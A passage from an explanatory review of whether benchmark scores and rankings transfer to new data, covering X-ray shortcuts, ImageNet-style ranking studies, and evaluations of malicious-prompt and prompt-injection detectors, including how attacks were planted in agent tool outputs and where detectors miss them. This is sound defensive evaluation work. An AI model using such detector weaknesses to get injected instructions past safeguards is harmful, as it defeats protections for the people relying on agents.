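Researchers can test for shortcuts directly, for example by hiding the markers or everything outside the lungs, but they don't always. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a classifier for COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia at one new hospital and acknowledges that it ran no such checks. Its result there makes hospital-specific shortcuts less likely, but doesn't rule out shortcuts that work at more than one hospital.

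### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the same idea to detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system reads. Two datasets of password-extraction attempts were so alike that Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17.

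The detectors are simple linear classifiers. Fomin runs each prompt through a language model and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, has 4,096 of these. The classifier multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

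Fomin tested the classifiers in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, Dᵢ, and tests on that one:

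LODOᵢ = score of f₋ᵢ on Dᵢ,

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without Dᵢ. This requires as many training runs as there are datasets.

With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. That may look like a modest drop, but it means that the chance of ranking a random malicious prompt below a random benign one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, with the largest for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B. (The two scores given for that model, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9 points.)

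The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on the six datasets that have an official test set.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
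| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so only the large differences mean much. On Jayavibhav, which is an even mix of benign and malicious prompts, the classifier went from nearly always right to wrong almost a third of the time.

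Misplaced thresholds explain some of these losses. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 could also be too low, because it ranks prompts from 17 datasets together even though a different classifier scored each dataset, and their scores may not be comparable. Neither problem affects AUROC within a single dataset, which ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections. So at least some of the classifiers had real trouble telling unfamiliar attacks from harmless text.

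Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and could benefit from doubts about existing detectors. But the main result concerns Fomin's own classifiers, and the code is public. The comparison with other detectors needs more care. Fomin writes in the summary that the new classifier beats Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks (those hidden in other material) at the same false-positive rate. But the detailed results show that it catches 20.5% of them, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2.

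### Do single-class datasets cause the gap?

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only benign or only malicious prompts, so a classifier that recognises one of them also knows the label. The gap could therefore be a result of how Fomin assembled the collection, so Fomin also calculated it for five datasets that contain both classes, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation, with gaps of 3.4 to 22.2 points on the individual datasets.

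This shows that the gap isn't limited to tests on single-class datasets. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on those datasets, because Fomin doesn't say whether they were also removed from the training data. If they weren't, shortcuts learned from them could have caused some of the errors on the mixed datasets. Training a classifier only on mixed datasets would settle this.

Mixed datasets can also contain their own shortcuts. Fomin compares the problem to earlier findings on language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the people hired to write contradictions often just insert "not", a classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that word, without comparing the sentences. Researchers call such traces of the writers' habits annotation artifacts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons*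 (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which Fomin cites, looks at the related problem of models that rely on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

### Looking for the shortcuts themselves

A gap between two scores doesn't reveal what the classifier relied on. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and checked how much each coefficient depended on any single dataset. If wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j with all the datasets in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset i, the feature's retention is

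rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all 18 datasets, 0.5 when one particular dataset is left out, and at least 1.8 when any other is left out. Its retention is 0.5/2.0, or 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were in Gemma-3-27B (44%). The cut-off matters a lot, since the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

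Some of these features could still be genuine signs of an attack. Fomin traces six of Llama's 14 shortcuts to Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password. Leaving Mosscap out would shrink the coefficient of any feature that recognises such attempts, even if the feature would work well elsewhere.

A classifier trained on the sparse features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Liu and He's network recognised image collections in much the same way. But when Fomin removed Llama's 14 shortcut features, average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for the missing ones. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Zech and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion because they changed the training data directly.

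*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which released detectors responded more to harmful-sounding content than to the structure of an attack.

### The fixes that failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in the average LODO result, in percentage points. All the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which used Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change |
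|---|---|
| Train the detector while a second classifier tries to name the dataset, and reward the detector for hiding it | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Reduce the weight of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance benign and malicious prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
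| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to removing the gap. The first produced large gains on some datasets but losses on others. Fomin acknowledges that the search for good settings was not exhaustive.

Removing the 16 directions did more harm than removing 16 random ones, which changed the result by only 0.02 points on average. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to recognise attacks. For example, the layout of a tool's output might show which dataset a prompt came from and also help a classifier find an instruction hidden in that output. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 on a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs.

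DeGrave and colleagues describe a more basic limit on methods that hide the source of each case. If all the positive cases come from one source and all the negatives from another, hiding the source also hides the label. A developer would need to find positive cases from the source that supplied the negatives, or negative cases from the source that supplied the positives.

### What leave-one-dataset-out testing can show

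Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is useful for spotting same-source scores that may be too high, and it is quick because linear classifiers take only minutes to retrain. Goehausen and Sousa use it as one of several checks on their own detector, along with a control in which the labels are random. LODO can also show that a detector depends on a particular kind of example. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench when HarmBench was left out.

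But a low LODO score doesn't prove that a classifier learned shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, and a classifier can fail on unfamiliar attacks without having learned shortcuts. Fomin measured how much related datasets help by leaving out whole categories. Average accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was missing from the training data and 44.6% when both were missing.

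The result also depends on how many sources remain for training. Qiu and Li trained on only one public dataset at a time. A comparison classifier trained on the TomGibbs dataset wrongly flagged 47.3% of the safe items in other datasets, on average, and missed 16.7% of the harmful ones. Their own method, JDPI, reduced false alarms to 32.6% but missed 26.1% of the harmful items. A classifier trained on many datasets can at least learn that no single format marks an item as harmful.

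LODO scores can also be too high, because the left-out dataset is itself a public benchmark. It may have been built with the same software, source conversations or labelling model as the training datasets, as with WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Traces of that shared method would still predict the label in the left-out dataset, but not when a bank uses the classifier. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so some left-out prompts were also in the training data. The left-out prompts may also have been in the pretraining data of the language model that supplies the activations.

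A detector in use may also receive inputs in a form that none of the benchmarks share. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that released detectors work best on inputs in a form similar to their training data. Fomin adds that LODO uses fixed examples, so it can't measure how well a detector would work against attackers who adapt to it. Accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, and a bank can't tell from those results where in that range the accuracy on its own customers' messages would fall.

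## Whether the best classifier on a benchmark is the best elsewhere

For a bank that only needs the best available detector, the ranking of detectors matters more than their scores, and the ranking sometimes stays the same on new data even when the scores drop. Recht and colleagues found that every model scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but the order of the models hardly changed. Whether a ranking holds elsewhere depends on how similar the models are and how the new cases differ from the old ones.

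### How to compare two rankings

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. *STRABLE* writes it as

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs ordered differently / all pairs),

so the share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − τ)/2. Suppose one benchmark ranks four classifiers A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The rankings disagree on two of the six pairs, A–B and C–D, so τ is 1 − 2 × 2/6, or 0.33. A τ of 0 means that they disagree on half of the pairs, so the first ranking predicts the second no better than a coin toss.

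Many studies report Spearman's ρ instead, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of rank positions. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of classifiers and d is how many places each one moves. In the example all four move by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Anyone who put 0.6 into the formula for τ would conclude that the rankings disagree on 20% of pairs, when they actually disagree on 33%.

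Neither measure accounts for the performance gap between classifiers that trade places, so a swap between two nearly equal classifiers counts as much as one between a good classifier and a useless one. Chance also matters when there are few classifiers. With 15, two unrelated rankings will give a τ between about −0.38 and 0.38 in 95% of cases. *STRABLE* adds that a benchmark agrees better with the true ranking than with a second benchmark of the same size from the same population, because chance affects both benchmarks. A low τ between two small benchmarks can therefore understate how well each matches the true ranking.

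### Linear trends in accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest favourable evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on new examples from its training source and on examples from a shifted source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, with both axes on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, though usually not the line of equal accuracy.

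The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
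| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Same pictures with simple random noise | 0.44 |

The trend didn't hold at all on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for testing tumour detection. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

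A high R² is also weak evidence that the best few models keep their order. Miller and colleagues deliberately included weak models, such as networks trained on 1% of the data. When accuracies are so spread out, a line can fit very well even if the top five models change order.

### Why the order can survive

A calculation helps explain these results. One classifier's lead over another is the share of cases that only the first gets right, minus the share that only the second gets right. Suppose A leads B by 5 points because A alone is right on 7% of cases and B alone on 2%. If A's share stayed the same, B's would have to grow to 3.5 times its size for B to catch up. If the two made very different errors, the same lead could come from shares of 25% and 20%, and B's share would have to grow by only a quarter.

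Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured how often a weaker classifier is right and a stronger one wrong on the same example. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of examples for every pair and fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. This similarity helps keep rankings stable, though it also makes a second classifier a poor backup.

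Similarity alone isn't enough to produce a straight line. Mania and Sra describe three classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, each right on every case that the weaker ones get right. If cases that only the weakest gets wrong become four times as common, and cases that only the strongest gets right disappear, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle classifier is then far above the line through the other two and as accurate as the strongest.

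A limited shift isn't enough on its own either. In another of Mania and Sra's examples, the three classifiers have the same accuracies but make errors independently. A shift no larger, by their measure, than the one between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set could change the accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the weakest classifier ahead of the middle one. They prove that the points must lie close to a line when the models are similar in this way and the shift is limited.

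Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on an artificial problem with two classes whose examples form two round clouds. If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and otherwise moves the centres in a random direction, then for linear classifiers in many dimensions

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier that was 95% accurate falls to about 87% and one that was 85% accurate falls to about 77%, so their order stays the same.

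The formula can fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the simple noise with noise that varied in the same pattern as the pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The formula can also fail if some models' pretraining data contain information about the shift, or if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. The last case matters for security because attackers can look for whatever the leading detector misses.

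### ImageNot

Most of these tests keep the same classes and change the pictures. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed almost everything except the size. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the classes are the same. Software chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A neural network could tell the two datasets apart 97% of the time.

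Salaudeen and Hardt took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to recent networks, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Yet the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets (τ = 1). Each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet's was also nearly the same on both (r = 0.99).

The researchers knew the expected ranking, so they could have kept tuning a design until it matched. They guarded against this by giving every design the same tuning budget and changing the range of settings only if a model failed to train. Label noise evidently didn't prevent a fair comparison, at least between designs this far apart.

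That qualification matters because the nine designs cover about a decade of progress. When the researchers trained them on CIFAR-10, many of the best had overlapping margins of error. The experiment also compares methods rather than finished classifiers, so it can help a developer who will retrain on new data choose a design. But a bank that installs a trained detector also depends on that detector's training data, which ImageNot deliberately replaced. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's abilities.

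### Images collected for a practical purpose

ImageNet and ImageNot both consist of pictures from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, instead chose six datasets that people had collected for a particular job, such as diagnosing crop disease. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on each, with extensive tuning. Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results on these datasets, but the relationship was much weaker among models above 70% on ImageNet.

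| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Expected gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Dropping the weaker models tends to lower a correlation, because it leaves less variation to explain. But it doesn't by itself flatten the line, and most of the gains in the last column are tiny. The satellite task is a poor test, since nearly every model was already above 98.5% and had little room to improve. The eye-disease task had more room, and larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data raised scores there by at least 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, slightly more than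 the larger ResNet-152 (0.890).

Fang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the source of the pictures. An earlier study had found strong correlations between performance on ImageNet and on twelve other datasets, all taken from the web. Fang's team reproduced that study's CIFAR-10 result with their own procedure, so the procedure probably doesn't explain the difference. They also found that for four of the six tasks, average performance on the other practical tasks predicted the ranking of the models better than ImageNet did. A hospital might therefore learn more from results on several unrelated practical tasks than from one famous benchmark.

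These findings are compatible with ImageNot's. Both studies found that big differences between generations of models carry over to other datasets. Fang and colleagues looked separately at the stronger models, the ones most buyers would consider, and found that ImageNet scores were a poor guide to choosing among them.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) reports a similar pattern with newer models. The benchmark combines nine ecology tasks, such as recognising individual beluga whales and classifying plankton. Stevens tested 46 pretrained models, keeping their weights fixed and training only a simple classifier on top of each. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores. The rank correlation between the two (Spearman's ρ) was 0.55 for all 46 models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet.

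The fall from 0.55 to 0.42 is uncertain, because the 95% intervals (0.45 to 0.64 and 0.15 to 0.65) overlap heavily. Elsewhere the paper gives the fall as 0.82 to 0.55. Stevens also says that the worse of two models scores higher on ImageNet 22% of the time overall and 30% of the time among the stronger models. These percentages come from putting ρ into the formula for Kendall's τ. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the true shares would be nearer 31% and 36%.

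Stevens lists the best ImageNet performer from each model family, with its results on the nine BioBench tasks. Of these models, SigLIP 2 had the highest ImageNet score (88.9%) and the highest BioBench average, but it led on only one task. BioCLIP 2, a model built for biological images, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and led on three. V-JEPA scored 49.0% on ImageNet and was the best at recognising belugas, though it scored only 9.2 out of 100 on that task. Someone who needed one model for all nine tasks could have chosen it by ImageNet score, but someone with a single task would usually have missed the best model by doing so. Fine-tuning the whole models might have changed these results.

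### Tests without harmful shortcuts

Linear trends may be common partly because the tests leave out the kind of change that would break the trend. Salaudeen (who also led the ImageNot study), Chiou and colleagues examine tests meant to measure whether models cope with new conditions in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). If a shortcut that helped on the original test led to wrong answers under the new conditions, the models that relied on it most would tend to score higher on the original test and lower on the new one.

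Suppose one classifier detects collapsed lungs from the lung itself and is 85% accurate at any hospital. Another relies partly on the chest drain used to treat the condition, and it reaches 95% on a benchmark where most patients already have a drain. Its accuracy might be only 60% among untreated patients. The benchmark would rank the second classifier higher, even though the first is better for patients who still need a diagnosis.

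A test on which accuracy rises in a straight line therefore probably doesn't contain a strong shortcut of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the study, reports this linear trend in many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two popular collections of such tests. The researchers also found misleading correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites, so the problem isn't limited to images.

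This argument doesn't show that rankings usually fail in practice. If a classifier's real use contains no reversed shortcut, a test without one may represent that use well. But a hospital that has reason to suspect a shortcut can't rule it out from a linear trend on such a test, because the results would look the same whether or not the leading model relied on the shortcut.

A linear trend can also hide exceptions within a single test. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches the shifted examples for groups on which classifiers with higher original accuracy are no longer more accurate. It found such groups in widely used tests. A deliberate search will find some exceptions by chance, but the examples in these groups had related content, which makes chance a less likely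 explanation.

### Rankings of language models

Results for text are also mixed. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, ranks 24 models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as sorting books by subject. Its rankings were similar to those on two collections of real records. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, ρ was 0.88 with one collection and 0.78 with the other. The researchers then set a pass mark of 0.6 before testing the agreement on four versions of the subject task, and all four passed. These conditions favour agreement, since every version concerned the subjects of books.

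The agreement was much weaker when the task changed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on practical tasks. The models moved six or seven places on average, and the top three mostly differed between the two lists.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites results for teams whose AI agents received both a public and a hidden score. For planning, the two rankings agreed fairly well (ρ = 0.69 across 20 teams), although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out tasks, ρ was −0.13. There were only 13 entries, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible, but the result doesn't support choosing an agent by its public rank.

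### Fifteen prompt-injection detectors

Liu asked whether benchmark rankings can guide the choice of a prompt-injection detector for an AI agent, and compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions, some with inserted attacks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents that use tools such as calendars and shop databases. (The τ in τ-bench has nothing to do with Kendall's.)

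For the two agent benchmarks, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then placed attacks in the underlying data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as attacked if it differed from the clean version. A simple search for the attack text would have missed many cases because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats outputs.

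Liu's main measure was the share of attacks a detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless items. Liu set this threshold separately on each benchmark, using the test data. This makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in use, but it rules out badly placed thresholds as the cause of the changes in rank. Liu measured false alarms separately, at each detector's default threshold. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, with all figures in percent.

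| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 29.5 | 11.0 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 46.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
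| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 30.1 | 66.9 |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to cut false alarms to 1%, it missed almost every attack, because some harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks.

Across all fifteen detectors, Kendall's τ for detection was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so the two rankings disagreed on about half of the pairs of detectors. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, so those rankings disagreed on slightly more than a third of pairs. None of these values was statistically significant. With so few detectors, the last two are compatible with anything from no agreement to fairly good agreement.

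Rankings by false-alarm rate were more consistent. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.67, so the rankings disagreed on only about a sixth of detector pairs (the share is approximate because several detectors tied at zero). However, false-alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict those on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. An agent that stopped whenever this detector flagged something would fail 69.1% of its AgentDojo tasks with no attacker involved.

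Despite the low τ between the agent benchmarks, their rankings partly match at the top. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both, and Wolf Defender came second on AgentDojo and third on τ-bench. But Prismor, which came third on AgentDojo, caught only 15.2% of the attacks on τ-bench.

These results come from simulations and fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would probably get more attacks past it. τ-bench also had no attacks of its own, so Liu inserted them into product names, and acknowledges that another location could favour other detectors.

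### What the detectors had seen in training

Only two of the detectors' developers had published enough for Liu to check their training data. PIGuard's data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. The 95.1% comes from the test half, and the audit found none of those texts in PIGuard's data, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised them. But both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. Nearly a third of BIPIA's clean emails were also in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% therefore measures how well PIGuard detects attacks from a source it was trained on, which a buyer couldn't learn from a table of benchmark results.

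A second overlap let Liu test whether having seen an attack's text helps a classifier when the material around it is new. The attacks in the τ-bench test came from another public collection, InjecAgent. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the collection's 62 attack texts, but in short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench it caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained a familiar attack and 55.8% of those that contained an unfamiliar one, so having seen the text gave no visible advantage. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, the comparison can't rule out a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

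The Horizon-Labs detector, which led on both agent benchmarks, showed the reverse. Liu searched five public datasets used to train it and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. Those datasets did contain other attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, so the detector had been trained on inputs of the right form.

Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs mattered more than overlap in attack text. PIGuard's results support this well, because the comparison on τ-bench involves one detector and one form of input. Horizon-Labs provides weaker evidence, because its detector differs from the older ones in other ways, including the length of text it can read. Liu searched only for exact copies, so the search could have missed paraphrased attacks. The conclusion fits Miller and colleagues' warning about pretraining, because detectors trained on different kinds of input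 needn't follow a single trend.

### When rankings carry over

A classifier's lead on a benchmark can carry over to other data only if the lead is real. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, far more than most comparisons use, and found no statistically significant difference between any two of the top ten. Rankings like this are most useful for ruling out weak models. A hospital could reasonably rule out the single decision tree, which came last, but it would have little reason to prefer the first model to the fifth.

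The measure also has to stay the same, or at least reward the same things. Fang and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy tracked accuracy on the melanoma task more closely than it tracked AUROC. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise require scores on one measure to be informative about the others before anyone extends a result to new benchmarks. Detectors can rank differently at a 1% false-alarm rate than at the default threshold, and a bank needs the ranking for the setting it will use.

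A classifier with a clear lead on the right measure may lose it on other data if the candidates were trained on different data. The ImageNot ranking held when every design was trained on the new dataset under the same rules. A ranking of already trained classifiers may not hold, because one candidate may have trained on the benchmark's own source or relied on a shortcut that the others never learned. BIPIA would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a detector for a bank whose agent reads account records, since one of the fifteen detectors was trained on BIPIA's emails and tables, and the bank's records would have a different form.

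## Ways to depend less on shared benchmarks, and how well they work

A bank that can't rely on BIPIA's ranking can test the detectors on its own customers' messages. This is the most direct way to find out which detector works best for the bank, but somebody has to label the messages, and the result is of little use to anyone else. Other remedies include changing how a whole field tests its models, replacing the trained classifier, and trying to make several classifiers fail on different cases.

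### A local test set

To build a local test set, the bank's staff draw recent messages at random and label them by the bank's definition of harm, without seeing any detector's output. They then run every candidate detector on the same messages. The test therefore reflects the content of the bank's messages and how often they are harmful.

The number of messages depends on how precise the answer has to be. To measure a share p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the bank needs about

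n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| What the bank measures | Margin | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of about 90% | ±5 points | 140 messages |
| Accuracy of about 90% | ±2 points | 860 messages |
| False-positive rate of about 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 safe messages |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula doesn't work when a detector makes no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases, so a detector with no false alarms on 300 safe messages might have a false-positive rate of 1%.

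Comparing two detectors often takes fewer messages than measuring either one precisely, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the messages that exactly one of them gets right. If those make up 10% of messages, a sample of about 430 messages is enough to estimate the difference to within 3 percentage points.

These figures hold only if the messages are random draws from actual use. If staff label the messages that customers complained about, the detector's mistakes will be overrepresented, and a larger sample of complaints won't correct this. Labelling only flagged messages would reveal false alarms but no misses. The draws also have to be independent. If staff take m messages from each customer, and r is the correlation between the detector's errors on two messages from one customer, then n messages contain as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With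 ten messages from each of 86 customers and a correlation of 0.3, the 860 messages contain as much information as about 230 independent ones, and the margin is almost 4 points instead of 2.

Random sampling is inefficient when harmful posts are rare. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built what amounts to a local test set for the social network Bluesky. They drew 1,000 random posts published between March and December 2025, and two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's categories of harm. Only 2.7% of the posts, about 27, were unsafe. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of these, but with so few unsafe posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Narrowing that range to ±5 points would take about 340 unsafe posts, which would mean drawing about 12,600 posts at random.

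Staff can reduce the work by sampling suspicious messages more heavily, as long as they record each message's chance of selection. If they label every message that any detector scores highly and one in 50 of the rest, each harmful message found in the second group counts as 50. The estimate is still unbiased, but one or two harmful messages from that group can change it a lot.

Testing only on known violations, which are easy to collect, can make a classifier look better than it is. Majumdar and colleagues also assembled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and judged 83.7% of them unsafe. Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 both had an F1 score of 92 on these posts, but a filter that flagged every post would score 91. On the random posts, Gemini scored 60 and GPT-5.6 scored 41.

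### Refreshed and hidden test sets

A local test set becomes less reliable over time, because staff choose detectors by its results and customers start to write about new things. The Ladder and the reusable holdout can slow the damage from choosing detectors this way, but only new messages help when customers' topics change. The bank could label 140 random messages a month, enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 points for each month and about 2 points over six months. A detector's measured accuracy could then differ by up to 7 points between two months by chance. To compare a new detector with an old one, staff have to run both on the same month's messages, since one month's may be harder than another's.

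In a competition, organisers set a new task, keep the test answers private, and let many teams work on it in parallel for a limited time. Sculley and colleagues want the field to treat a steady supply of such competitions as its standard of evidence, with new tasks each time instead of reused data. Models can't memorise published answers if the task really is new. The small gaps between public and private scores on Kaggle suggest that competitions also limit adaptive overfitting.

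But Sculley and colleagues conclude that a competition has more ways to go wrong than to go right, and their own examples show how easily hidden answers leak. In a contest to find alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had a lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a tiny difference in the averages that was enough to identify them. In an earthquake contest, some teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data.

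Hiding the test answers doesn't remove a shortcut in both the training and test data, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. A hidden test also uses the organisers' sample rather than a bank's own messages. If a bank tests a vendor's detector over the internet, it has to send the vendor its test messages, and those messages are compromised from then on under the rule that Sculley and colleagues propose.

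### Suites of many datasets

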